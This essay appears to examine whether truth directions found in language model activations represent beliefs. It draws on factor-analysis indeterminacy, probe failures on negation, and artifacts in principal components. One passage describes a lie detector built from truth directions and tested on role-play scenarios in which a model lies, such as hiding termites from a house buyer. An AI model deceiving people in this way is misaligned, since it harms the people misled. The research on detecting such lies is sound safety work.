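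Two independent coin tosses, a and b, each worth 1 or −1, have four combinations, which form the corners of a square. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, which, like a and b, have a variance of one and are uncorrelated. But they are not independent, because exactly one of them is always zero. Independent component analysis looks for axes on which the scores are fully independent, so it recovers a and b, apart from their order and signs. It works when the real factors are independent and at most one of them is Gaussian.

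One way to search for such axes is to scale the scores on each axis to a variance of one and compare their average fourth powers. This average is 1 for a coin toss, 2 for either of the mixtures above and 3 for a Gaussian variable. Mixtures of independent factors look more Gaussian than the factors themselves, so the method selects the axes with the least Gaussian scores.

A sparse factor is close to zero for most people and large for a few. Its average fourth power is usually well above 3, and mixing it with another independent sparse factor lowers that average. Maximising fourth powers can therefore recover sparse factors, and varimax does this when applied to factor scores instead of loadings. The simplest axes are then also the real ones, so preferring simple structure is more than a matter of taste. This result depends on the factors being sparse. A coin toss has the lowest possible average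 fourth power, so the same search applied to a and b would choose the two mixtures.

Correlations also cannot distinguish a graded factor from a division into groups. *Factor Analysis* notes that any linear Gaussian model with k factors has the same averages and covariances as some mixture of k + 1 clusters. A single direction of variation among statements could therefore reflect a graded level of confidence or a split into true and false. Plotting the statements' positions along that direction can help only if the clusters are far enough apart to form two peaks.

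### Scores that the tests leave open

Score indeterminacy is a separate problem that remains even when there is only one factor and we know its loadings exactly. It arises because k tests leave k + 1 unknowns for each person, as we saw in the discussion of g. Johnson (2014), in *Realism and Uncertainty of Unobservable Common Causes in Factor Analysis*, explains how large the problem can be.

Let f be the factor, with a variance of one, and let f̂ be the best estimate of it from a weighted sum of the test scores. The variance of f̂ is ρ², the share of the factor's variance that the tests can predict. The remainder, u = f − f̂, has variance 1 − ρ² and does not correlate with any test. Now reverse the sign of the remainder to get f* = f̂ − u. This second version also has a variance of one and correlates with each test exactly as f does, so it meets every requirement of the model. The correlation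 between the two versions is

ρ² − (1 − ρ²) = 2ρ² − 1

The psychometrician Louis Guttman showed in 1955 that the correlation between two valid versions of a factor can be as low as 2ρ² − 1, where ρ² is the share of the factor's variance that the observed variables explain. If ρ² is 0.5, the two versions can be uncorrelated. If ρ² is lower, they can be negatively correlated, so that people who score high on one version tend to score low on the other.

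In Johnson's example, four tests have loadings of 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. Together they predict about 74 per cent of the factor's variance, yet two versions of the factor can correlate at only 0.48, so each accounts for just 23 per cent of the other's variance. The versions can also differ in how they distribute ability. If the part of the factor that the tests don't predict is symmetrical, ability is spread evenly around the average. If that part is skewed, there is a small group of exceptionally able people and no matching group at the bottom. The test scores are the same in both cases, and the problem would remain even if we had tested the whole population.

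McDonald (1974), in *The Measurement of Factor Indeterminacy*, rejects Guttman's measure of indeterminacy. He holds that a factor is uniquely defined but unobservable, so there is one factor whose values we cannot determine exactly, rather than many competing factors. He argues for returning to the older measures, which have no disturbing consequences for the model. Both sides accept the algebra but disagree about how to interpret it. On either view, a low ρ² is a good reason not to infer much from one person's factor score.

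Adding tests reduces the problem. If p tests each have a loading of √0.3, as in the earlier example where all tests correlate at 0.3, then ρ² = 0.3p/(0.3p + 0.7), which rises toward 1 as p grows.

| Number of tests | Share of the factor that the tests predict (ρ²) | Lowest correlation between two versions (2ρ² − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.46 | −0.08 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
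| 4,096 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

The improvement depends on the new tests measuring the same factor as the old ones. Johnson imagines a researcher who has four tasks that involve mentally rotating objects and adds a fifth that involves finding one's way from written directions. The factor behind all five may be a broader spatial ability, and there may be no fact about whether it is still the original factor.

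Adding more tests does not resolve the rotation ambiguity, because oᵀw always fits as well as w, however many columns w has. With a thousand more verbal tests and a thousand more mathematical ones, we could locate each person almost exactly in the plane of the two factors, but we still could not tell whether the real abilities run along the general and contrasting axes or along the verbal and mathematical ones.

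For activations, rotation is the more serious of the two problems. We can calculate a statement's position on a direction exactly, as a sum, so no part of it is hidden. Later layers can use only what earlier activations contain, so a variable that the model relies on cannot have a part that is missing from all of those activations. But if true and false statements differ within a plane, we still have to decide which lines in that plane correspond to variables in the model.

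### Probes that fail on "not"

This question became pressing when a probe failed on negated statements. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt a probe designed by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, a small neural network rather than a single direction, and applied it to Meta's LLaMA 30b. They trained it on labelled statements, few of them negated, about subjects such as animals, cities and companies. It then correctly classified 81 to 83 per cent of statements about scientific facts, depending on the layer, a subject it had not seen in training. On negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", its accuracy fell to between 37 and 41 per cent.

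They then added the affirmative facts to the training set, along with 550 negated statements about companies. Accuracy on negated facts rose only to between 53 and 60 per cent. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned a feature that matches truth in the training statements but not elsewhere. *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, a shorter version of their paper, lists possible such features, starting with "true and contains no negation".

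That feature does not fit the numbers very well. A probe that detected it would label every negated statement false, and since about half of them were false, it would be right about half the time. The actual probe was right only 37 per cent of the time, so it tended to get negated statements backwards. A feature that reverses when "not" appears would explain this better.

### A worked example with truth and polarity

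Suppose that the centred activation for a statement is

h = τ(g + s·p)

Here τ is a statement's truth, 1 if true and −1 if false, and s is its polarity, 1 if affirmative and −1 if negated. The directions g and p are perpendicular in activation space. The set contains equal numbers of all four combinations of truth and polarity, so the two are independent. A statement's position along g depends on τ, and its position along p depends on the product τs.

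The product τs is the truth value of the sentence without the "not". "Paris is not in Japan" is true, but its τs is −1 because "Paris is in Japan" is false. A direction for τs could therefore reflect whether the model associates Paris with Japan, regardless of whether the sentence is negated. This would be real knowledge about the world rather than a judgement about whether the sentence is true.

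If g and p have equal length, the four kinds of statement lie at the corners of a square. The variance is the same in every direction of the plane, so there is no unique first principal component. In practice, noise or a slight imbalance among the statements would determine which direction came first. Other rules do give specific axes, but not the same ones. Since τ and τs are independent and always 1 or −1, like the two coin tosses, independent component analysis gives g and p. A rule that favours sparsity gives g + p and g − p, because affirmative statements vary only along the first and negated statements only along the second.

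Both pairs of axes describe the same activations, but the choice between them affects the argument from a direction to a belief. With g and p as the axes, the model has one variable for the truth of any statement and another for truth times polarity. With g + p and g − p, it has one variable for the truth of affirmative statements and another for the truth of negated ones, but no general variable for truth. The argument's third premise, that a single internal variable for truth explains the sorting, therefore holds only with the first pair.

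Now let p be twice as long as g. The variance along p is four times the variance along g, so p is the first principal component, with 80 per cent of the total variance. The correlation between τs and τ is the average of s, which is zero in a balanced set. The dominant direction therefore doesn't help distinguish true statements from false ones, even though another direction in the activations separates them perfectly.

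The table shows the results in this case for a probe trained only on affirmative statements. The probe learns the direction g + p because those statements differ along it.

| Statement | Truth | Position along g | Position along p | Position on the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | True | 1 | 2 | 2.24 |
| Paris is in Japan | False | −1 | −2 | −2.24 |
| Paris is not in Japan | True | 1 | −2 | −1.34 |
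| Paris is not in France | False | −1 | 2 | 1.34 |

The probe sorts affirmative statements perfectly and gets every negated one wrong. In general, its success on negated statements depends on (g + p)·(g − p), which equals the squared length of g minus the squared length of p. The probe transfers to negated statements if g is longer, swaps true and false on them if p is longer, and does no better than guessing if the lengths are equal.

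Labels can solve this part of the problem. In a balanced set that includes both polarities, the contributions of p cancel, and the difference of means is exactly 2g. But if p is twice as long as g, negated statements must make up more than 37.5 per cent of the set before the difference of means stops inverting. The 550 that Levinstein and Herrmann added were only about 3 per cent of their training statements. Their probe could have learned a more complicated rule than a difference of means, but the small share may help explain why the extra training helped so little.

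### Two truth directions in real models

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, fitted almost the same equation to real activations. They used statements on six topics, each in an affirmative and a negated form, and recorded the activations at the final full stop in layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B. Their model is

activation ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τs·t_P

where μ is the average activation for the set of statements in question. They estimated both directions by least squares, without requiring them to be perpendicular. The general truth direction, t_G, plays the role of g, and the polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, plays the role of p.

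The directions were fitted on five topics and tested on the sixth. The general direction classified both affirmative and negated statements well. The polarity-sensitive direction also classified affirmative statements well, but its accuracy on negated ones was close to zero. A direction learned only from affirmative statements mixes the general and polarity-sensitive directions, which explains the failures Levinstein and Herrmann found. The same two-dimensional pattern appeared in Gemma-7B and LLaMA2-13B.

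Bürger and colleagues acknowledge that they could have described the same plane using one direction for affirmative statements and another for negated ones. They prefer t_G and t_P because numerical comparisons such as "Fifty-one is smaller than sixty-two" separate by truth along t_G but not along t_P. This is better evidence than the original fit because the comparisons are a new kind of statement, which t_G and t_P describe more simply than the alternative pair does. It favours t_G as a general description of truth, but it does not show that the model computes t_G as a single quantity.

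Their principal components agree fairly well with this choice. They first subtracted each topic's average, then averaged the true and the false statements separately within each set, which left mainly the variation related to truth. For affirmative statements alone, the first component explained about 60 per cent of that variance. For affirmative and negated statements together, the first two components explained more than 60 per cent. The first had a cosine similarity of 0.87 with t_G, which still leaves an angle of about 30 degrees between them, and the second had a cosine similarity of 0.93 with t_P. Adding statements joined by "and" or "or" did not produce a third large component.

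Some of the information that separates true statements from false ones lies outside the plane. After Bürger and colleagues removed both directions from the activations, a new probe could still separate true and false statements about cities. They suggest that each topic has its own features that correlate with truth, so they used equal numbers of statements from each topic to estimate t_G.

They also built a lie detector from t_G and a second direction, which separates affirmative from negated statements and adjusts the cut-off. They tested it on role-playing scenarios, such as an estate agent with a motive to hide termites in a house. The detector correctly classified 95 per cent of 104 replies that were clearly lies or clearly truthful, against 79 per cent for an ordinary logistic probe. Separating truth from polarity therefore improved lie detection in scenarios quite unlike the training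 statements, although the set was small and one author had sorted the replies by hand.

### How the balance shifts with depth and with the model

The relative size of the two directions varies. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on plain statements that a city is in a country, at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and tested them on the negated versions. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and ranking every false statement above every true one gives 0. Between layers 4 and 10, the probes were nearly perfect on plain statements but had an AUROC of about 0 on negated ones. In the middle layers, they began to work well on negated statements too.

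The variance related to truth shifted from t_P to t_G across the layers. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 0.38 of it and t_G for about 0.1, close to the four-to-one ratio in the worked example, where the affirmative probe inverts completely. At layer 12 each accounted for about 0.33, and in the middle layers t_G dominated as t_P's share shrank. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the plane found at layer 12 reflects a stage in the model's processing rather than a universal property of truth directions. Plausibly, the early layers match the city with the country, and the model takes "not" into account only later.

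Vicidomini found a similar inversion in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the small model whose dominant direction followed polarity in a mixed set. A direction fitted to affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction had an AUROC of 0.954 on the negated ones. The truth directions for affirmative and negated statements pointed partly in opposite directions (cosine similarity −0.415). In the worked example, that cosine would make p about 1.6 times as long as g.

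Depth does not explain every failure, since Levinstein and Herrmann probed only the last few layers of LLaMA 30b. The model also matters. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions, in eight Llama models of increasing capability. The probes transferred on none of the topics in the two versions of Llama-2-7B, four in each of Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in its instruction-tuned version. Bao and colleagues argue that the weaker models represent truth inconsistently, and that simple probes are good enough when a model represents it consistently.

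The trend is suggestive, but they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a low threshold. They also probed only one layer in each model. For Llama-3.1-8B this was layer 12, or layer 13 in the instruction-tuned version, which is about where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong. The worked example predicts near-chance performance at that point, so small differences between topics could decide which topics pass. A later layer in the same model might have given a better result.

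### Largest variance depends on the units

The worked example treats a step along g and a step along p as equally large. Suppose g lies along one coordinate and p along another, and we multiply the first coordinate by three. The variance along g rises from 1 to 9, while the variance along p stays at 4. The dominant direction now follows truth instead of truth times polarity, although the statements and the information in the activations are the same. Psychologists have this problem when one test has a maximum of 10 and another a maximum of 100, so they usually rescale all scores to a variance of one. Researchers could do the same with activations, but that is also a choice that can change which direction is dominant.

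Vicidomini tried a different kind of rescaling, which gave every difference between a true statement and its false counterpart the same length. The dominant direction hardly moved in any of four models, with cosine similarities of 0.97 to 0.98 between the old and new directions, so the result did not come from a few pairs with very large differences. This rescaling did not change the relative units of the coordinates.

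The choice of units is part of a more general choice of inner product, the rule that defines lengths and angles. The usual rule is the w·h that gives a statement's projection, but the model's outputs do not single it out. In its last step, a language model gives each possible next token a score u·h, where h is the final activation and u is a list of weights for that token. Take any matrix A that has an inverse, and replace every h with Ah and every u with (A⁻¹)ᵀu. Then

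(A⁻¹)ᵀu · Ah = u·h

so every score and every probability stays the same. The variances and the angles between directions generally change. There is less freedom at earlier layers, because models such as Llama divide an activation by its overall size before most calculations, and this gives ordinary length a role in what the model computes.

If the covariance matrix of the activations h has an inverse, we can choose an invertible matrix A so that the transformed activations Ah have variance one in every direction, and then no direction is dominant. For any invertible A, if a direction w separates true statements from false ones, (A⁻¹)ᵀw separates the transformed activations in the same way, because (A⁻¹)ᵀw · Ah = w · h for every statement. Changing the inner product can therefore change which direction is dominant without changing how accurately the statements can be classified.

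## What makes a direction dominant

Even with the units fixed, a direction can have more variance than any other for reasons unrelated to how much the model relies on it. The researcher may have chosen statements that differ mostly in one respect. Some kinds of data produce a large, orderly first component without any underlying cause. In transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, a few coordinates can be thousands of times larger than the rest. Training also gives some features more variance than others, even when the network computes them equally well.

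### The mix of statements

Suppose that a feature has two values, such as true and false. Along some direction, the activations for the two values lie a distance d apart, and a fraction q of the statements have the second value. If we put the first group at 0 and the second at d, the average position is qd and the average squared position is qd². The variance is therefore

qd² − (qd)² = d²q(1 − q)

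The researcher determines q, while d depends on the model. The factor q(1 − q) peaks at 0.25 when the set is balanced and falls to zero as one of the values disappears.

Suppose truth has d = 2 and sentence type, such as short or long, has d = 3, along perpendicular directions. The two features are independent, and half the statements are true.

| Share of the rarer sentence type | Variance from sentence type | Variance from truth | Dominant direction |
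|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.25 | 1.00 | Sentence type |
| 20% | 1.44 | 1.00 | Sentence type |
| 12.7% | 1.00 | 1.00 | Neither |
| 5% | 0.43 | 1.00 | Truth |

Changing the set from 500 sentences of each type to 950 of one and 50 of the other therefore changes the dominant direction from sentence type to truth. Truth's share of the variance from these two features rises from 31 to 70 per cent, although the model still gives each sentence the same activation.

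The result is worse if the two features are correlated. Suppose every true statement is short and every false one is long. The variances then add up to 3.25 along a single direction between the two features. This dominant direction separates the true statements from the false ones perfectly, but sentence length accounts for 69 per cent of its variance, so it would misclassify any long true statement or short false one.

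Researchers can also change the dominant direction on purpose. Abid, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Contrastive Principal Component Analysis*, superimposed handwritten 0s and 1s on photographs of grass. The first two components of the 5,000 images reflected the grass, and the two digits overlapped. They then took a background set of photographs of grass alone and looked for the direction v that maximises

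vᵀC_Xv − α·vᵀC_Yv

where C_X and C_Y are the covariance matrices of the main set and the background set, and α sets how heavily background variance counts against a direction. With α = 2, the 0s and 1s formed separate clusters.

In the example above, a balanced background set of short and long sentences that are neither true nor false would have a variance of 2.25 from sentence type and none from truth. Subtracting this variance with α = 1 leaves truth as the dominant direction. But the researcher has to decide beforehand which variation is uninteresting, so the resulting direction's dominance partly reflects that decision.

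In *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) produced a similar change in the first component of a language model's activations. The component had varied with an irrelevant word in the prompts, but after they grouped similar activations and rescaled each group separately, it varied with the correct answer instead.

### Components that come from order alone

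A random walk adds an independent random step to its position each time, so nothing steers it. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, nevertheless proved that its first principal component is very large. For a long walk in a space with many more dimensions than steps, the k-th component's share of the variance is

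6/(π²k²)

The first component of the random walk accounts for 61 per cent of the variance, the second for 15 and the third for 7, and the first twelve together account for 95 per cent. In so many dimensions, independent steps are almost perpendicular to one another, so the squared distance between two points on the walk is nearly proportional to the number of steps between them. All such walks therefore have almost the same shape, and their kth eigenvalue is proportional to 1/k². Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, dividing each eigenvalue by the total gives the kth component a share of 6/(π²k²).

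The result depends on the points forming a sequence. If a thousand activations were independent random points in 4,096 dimensions, with equal variance in every direction, their first component would account for only about 0.2 per cent of the variance.

The components of a random walk also look meaningful when plotted, and someone who saw only the plot could easily mistake the walk for steady progress towards a goal. After t of n steps, the position on the k-th component is proportional to cos(πkt/n). The walk therefore moves smoothly from one end of the first component to the other, and a plot of the first component against the second is a parabola. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein confirmed these shapes with a walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions.

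Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein were studying how a network's parameters change during training. *The purposeful drunkard*, a forum post, applies the warning to activations tracked from layer to layer. Each layer of a transformer adds its result to the activation from the layer before, so the path through the layers can resemble a random walk, and a curve in the plot may not reflect any pattern in the processing. A comment on the post adds that such a curve does not rule out a pattern either. When a process develops in stages, the first component tends to track time, and the extremes of the second tend to fall at the midpoint of development.

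Smoothness has a similar effect in other data, which is why simulations without any migration could closely match the gene maps of the Old World. Even when a simulated population does expand, the first component can run along the expansion or at right angles to it, depending on where the samples come from.

*Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) discusses "phantom oscillations", a related artifact that Maxwell Shinn described in neuroscience. Signals that vary smoothly, or that have the same shape but start at different times, can have oscillating components even when the signals themselves don't oscillate.

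An appendix to *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* shows how time shifts do this. Suppose that every neuron responds with the same bump-shaped signal z(t), and neuron i does so with strength aᵢ. One component describes all the responses. If researchers record the neurons in separate sessions, each response shifts by a small amount τᵢ and becomes

aᵢz(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢz(t) + aᵢτᵢz′(t)

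The term with z′(t), the slope of the bump, adds a second component even though there is still only one signal.

Most truth directions are unlikely to be artifacts of this kind, because the datasets are usually unordered lists of separate statements and the direction splits them into two groups. The risk is greater when researchers follow activations through a text, across layers or over training, or when the statements form a series, such as claims about successive years.

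### A few very large coordinates

If one of an activation's 4,096 coordinates has a standard deviation of 100 and the others each have a standard deviation of 1, that one coordinate accounts for 71 per cent of the total variance. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found coordinates of this kind in GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, four earlier language models whose activations have 768 coordinates. In the final layer of XLNet, one coordinate averaged 180, while the others averaged −0.084 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

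One to five coordinates dominated the cosine similarities between activations in the later layers. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed a single coordinate from layer 11 of BERT, the new similarities between pairs of tokens explained less than 5 per cent of the variance in the original ones.

Timkey and van Schijndel then set each coordinate to zero in turn and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The coordinates that dominated the similarities did not dominate the predictions, although the mismatch was smaller in BERT's final layer. These coordinates correlated strongly with punctuation and a token's position in the text. In such a model, a dominant direction among activations at the last token could partly reflect sentence length. Rescaling every coordinate to the same variance stopped these coordinates from dominating the similarities, which then agreed better with human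 judgements of word similarity.

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports even larger values in later models, but only at a few tokens. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest value was about 2,000, roughly 10,000 times the median. These massive activations appeared in the same two coordinates for every text, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

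To find out what the values do, Sun and colleagues changed them at the layer where they first appear. Setting them to zero made the model's predictions useless and cut its average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests from 68.95 to 36.75 per cent. Setting them to their averages over 100 texts left accuracy at 68.94 per cent and hardly affected the predictions. The values therefore work like the constant b in y = Wx + b. Attention is the weighting that determines how much one token draws on another, and later layers give most of it to the tokens that carry these values. When Sun and colleagues trained models with explicit constants in the attention calculation, massive activations did not develop.

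Later work supports this account. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) also describes massive activations as implicit constants that concentrate attention, and reports that in Gemma 3 they can exceed 65,536, the limit of a common 16-bit number format. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced them to a single coordinate in the input to one layer's feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. If that coordinate is large enough, or in some models small enough, the network's output contains massive activations.

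Massive activations vary a little from text to text, so they add variance, which a true constant would not. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest had an average of 2,557 and a standard deviation of 141, or a variance of about 19,900. The second largest had a variance of about 6,900. If the other 4,094 coordinates each have a standard deviation of 0.5, which is typical of the ordinary values that Sun and colleagues measured, their variances add up to only about 1,000. The first component at these tokens would then account for over 70 per cent of the variance. The model's performance depends on these values being large, but replacing them with their averages, which removes all of that variation, makes almost no difference to it.

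The mix of prompts can make the problem much worse. In LLaMA2-7B, only the first full stop in a text carries massive activations. If a researcher records the activation at the final full stop, and 99 per cent of the prompts have two sentences while the rest have one, only the one-sentence prompts have a massive activation at that token. The largest coordinate then contributes 2,557² × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 64,700, to the variance, so the dominant direction would separate one-sentence prompts from two-sentence ones.

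### What training makes large

Even with a balanced set and rescaled coordinates, variance does not measure how much a network uses a feature. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to compute two independent features of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. Each feature had its own output and each of its values was equally common, so neither feature was more important to the task. The networks learned both features perfectly and computed them correctly for new inputs.

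The easy feature nevertheless accounted for over 50 per cent of the variance in the last layer before the outputs, and the hard one for about 5 per cent, according to a follow-up paper, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025). By the variance formula, a tenfold difference in variance between two balanced features means that the easy one separates the activations by about three times the distance.

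A plot of the first two components showed two clusters that matched the easy feature but no visible trace of the hard one. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only those two components, the network still computed the easy feature perfectly. However, its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four components.

Part of the difference came from the order of learning. The network learned the easy feature almost at once, and that feature's variance kept growing while the network learned the hard one. Training on the hard feature first reduced the difference but did not eliminate it.

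The other part of the gap came from how networks compute hard features. A network can work out whether a sum is odd in several ways, each with its own intermediate results. Lampinen and colleagues therefore measured the variance due to every possible combination of the four relevant inputs, not just the variance due to the final answer. The gap disappeared when they used this broader measure and the network learned the hard feature first. Much of the activity that produces an answer can therefore lie outside the direction that represents the answer.

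Features present in 10 per cent of the examples also had less variance than equally difficult features present in half of them. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that networks learn common features earlier because they get more training on them. But some of the effect follows directly from the variance formula, since a feature with q = 0.1 has only 36 per cent of the variance of a balanced feature with the same separation d.

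Easy features also had more variance in transformers, and features that the model had to output earlier tended to have more variance too. But some image networks with connections that skip layers gave shape more variance than colour, although they learned colour first. In the small networks, combining one common training method with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, slightly favoured the hard feature.

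These results may help explain why the dominant direction in a language model seldom tracks truth, although none of the experiments tested truth. A model can detect a negation from the word "not", but to judge whether a city is in a country, it has to recall a fact and compare it with the sentence. This difference would fit Vicidomini's finding that the dominant direction followed polarity in a mixed set.

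### Variance as evidence of importance

A feature can have low variance and still be important. Lampinen and colleagues took the difference between the activations with and without each feature, then added multiples of it to the activations or subtracted them. Unless the change was extremely large, they could reverse every answer about either the easy or the hard feature without changing any about the other. The hard feature needed a smaller change because its two values lay closer together. Both directions therefore controlled the network's outputs, although one had about ten times the variance of the other.

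In principle, a system could use a feature that has no recognisable direction. Lampinen and colleagues give the example of homomorphic encryption, a way to calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Every intermediate result is encrypted, so a search for directions would reveal very little about the calculation. The technique is too slow for most practical uses, which may be one reason neural networks tend to have simpler representations. The example doesn't show that language models are likely to work this way.

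There is still a good case for treating variance as some evidence that a network uses a direction. The easy feature in these experiments was dominant, and the network used it. Most directions are irrelevant to the output. A network with two outputs, for example, can use at most two dimensions of its last layer to compute them. A researcher who ignored variance would therefore spend most of their time on irrelevant directions.

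Variance can also influence what a network learns next. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on their networks' activations, using labels that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied much more on the easy one. A dominant feature may therefore influence later training more, even if it was no more important to the original task.

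High-variance directions are a reasonable place to look first. But researchers who look only there risk what Lampinen and colleagues call a "streetlight effect", in which a field studies the features that are easiest to detect and overlooks others that matter. Interventions do not remove this risk, because researchers usually use methods that favour high variance to choose which directions to change.

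A truth direction's dominance is more informative if it persists when the researcher changes the mix of statements and rescales the largest coordinates. The dominance is then less likely to result from the choice of data or a few outlier coordinates, and the model probably separates the statements widely along that direction. But a feature other than truth that is easy to compute could pass the same checks, so even stable dominance is weak evidence that the direction represents truth.

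## What a belief variable would have to do

To look for better evidence than variance, we need to be clear about what a belief variable would be. Psychologists have proposed conditions for treating a latent variable as real, and philosophers have proposed conditions for treating something inside a language model as a belief. We need both sets of conditions because a variable inside a model can be real without being a belief.

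### When a latent variable is real

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, set two conditions for a test to measure an attribute. The attribute must exist, and variations in it must cause variations in the test results. A thermometer measures temperature because warmth makes the liquid inside it expand. A calendar can predict temperature but doesn't measure it, because temperature has no effect on the date.

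A truth direction that measures belief should track what the model takes to be true, even when the model is wrong. If a model wrongly takes Sydney to be the capital of Australia, the direction should place "Sydney is the capital of Australia" among the true statements. If it places the sentence among the false ones, the position must depend on something other than the model's belief, such as a clue in the wording.

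Some researchers avoid asking whether a latent variable exists by treating it as just a weighted sum of scores. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003) argues that this view is incompatible with factor models. If the variable is only the sum, each set of test items defines a different variable. It would then make no sense to ask whether items a and b measure the same thing as items b and c. A researcher also couldn't be mistaken about someone's position on the variable, because there would be no true position.

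The same reasoning applies to language models. A researcher who says that a probe misread a statement, or that two datasets revealed the same truth direction, assumes that something exists in the language model beyond the researcher's calculation. That assumption needs more evidence than a good fit. Borsboom and colleagues cite a demonstration that coin tosses, treated as answers to test questions, fit a standard measurement model perfectly.

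They also argue that a latent variable can explain differences between people without explaining how any one person thinks. Suppose that 70 per cent of people with a certain level of intelligence answer a question correctly. Each of them might have a 0.7 chance of getting it right on any attempt, or 70 per cent of them might always get it right and the rest always get it wrong. To tell which is true, psychologists would have to ask the same person repeatedly and erase their memory each time. Weinberger objected in 2015 that a latent variable can be a cause only if it acts within individuals. Borsboom, in *What is causal about individual differences?*, credits this argument with showing how strong the assumptions behind such models are.

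Truth directions also come from differences between cases, which here are statements. But researchers can run a model on the same sentence as often as they like, without earlier runs affecting later ones, and can intervene on its activations.

### Summaries and networks

A latent variable may also be a summary that its parts determine. Socioeconomic status, for example, combines income, education and neighbourhood. A pay rise increases a person's status on this measure, but the status doesn't cause the pay rise. Personality researchers, by contrast, understand dominance as a trait that causes people to agree with statements such as "I would make a good military leader". In a network account such as mutualism, the parts affect one another and no further variable causes them. A change would have different effects under each of the three accounts.

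| Account | Example | If one part changes | If the variable itself changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause | Dominance and questionnaire answers | The other parts stay the same | All the parts tend to change |
| Summary | Socioeconomic status | The summary changes, but the other parts need not | Impossible without changing a part |
| Network | Mental abilities that support one another | The change spreads to other parts | There is no separate variable to change |

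A statement's position on a direction, w·h, is a summary because it is a weighted sum of coordinates. It can still have effects, because the model may compute that sum. Each unit in a layer's feed-forward network starts by computing a weighted sum v·h, if we ignore the rescaling that comes first. If v equals w, the activation affects the unit only through its position on w. Suppose both are (0.6, 0.8). The activations (1, 0) and (−1, 1.5) then both have a position of 0.6, so they affect the unit identically.

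For a given direction, we can therefore ask whether a single earlier quantity made the coordinates vary together, and whether any later step uses their sum. The conditions in *The Concept of Validity* concern causes, but a belief variable must also have the right effects.

MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948), in *On a Distinction Between Hypothetical Constructs and Intervening Variables*, distinguish summaries of observations from claims that something exists. An intervening variable only summarises observations. (The term has nothing to do with interventions on activations.) Electrical resistance is an example, because giving a wire's resistance just means stating how much current a given voltage will produce. An electron is a hypothetical construct, because physicists claim that it is an entity behind the observations.

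The two kinds of concept need different evidence. If the observed laws hold, an intervening variable that summarises them is correct, and the only remaining question is whether it is convenient. A hypothetical construct can be wrong even if every law derived from it holds. For example, the theory that a gas consists of small moving particles implies that its pressure times its volume is constant at a fixed temperature, but that law could hold even if the particles didn't exist.

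Choosing intervening variables for convenience can leave many options open. The psychologist Clark Hull defined "habit strength" as the product of four terms, which depended on things like the number of rewards and the delay before each one. MacCorquodale and Meehl point out that different groupings of the terms would give 15 equivalent sets of intervening variables. We can't use the data to choose between these sets, just as we can't use correlations to choose between rotations of the factors.

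They also warn that a term for a summary can gradually become a term for a cause. Psychoanalysts may introduce libido as a general term for sexual needs, then explain behaviour by saying that libido flows or is dammed up. "Truth direction" could change its meaning in the same way. It may at first mean only the line that best separates a set of labelled statements, and nobody can deny that this line exists. But the term becomes a hypothetical construct once a researcher uses it to explain why a model lied.

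A proposed psychological variable also has to fit what we know about the underlying mechanism. Libido, for example, can't literally flow through pipes, because the nervous system has none. In language models, researchers can inspect every weight, although they don't understand what most of them do. Someone who proposes a belief variable can therefore look for the steps in the computation that set its value and those that use it.

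### Four criteria for belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes what those steps would have to achieve. The model would need to mark a sentence as true or false, or with a degree of confidence, and use that mark in working out its output. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for such a representation, each a matter of degree: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. The criteria are partly practical, because they want a representation that both works like a belief inside the model and helps people understand the model.

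#### Accuracy

Accuracy means that the representation is mostly right about statements on which we expect the model to have true beliefs. If it gives degrees of confidence, it should do well on a strictly proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters their best expected score when they report their real confidence. One such rule is the Brier score. In the version that Herrmann and Levinstein describe, a forecaster who reports confidence x in a statement earns 1 − (1 − x)² if it is true and 1 − x² if it is false. If the forecaster's real confidence is q, the expected score is

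q[1 − (1 − x)²] + (1 − q)(1 − x²) = 1 − q + q² − (x − q)²

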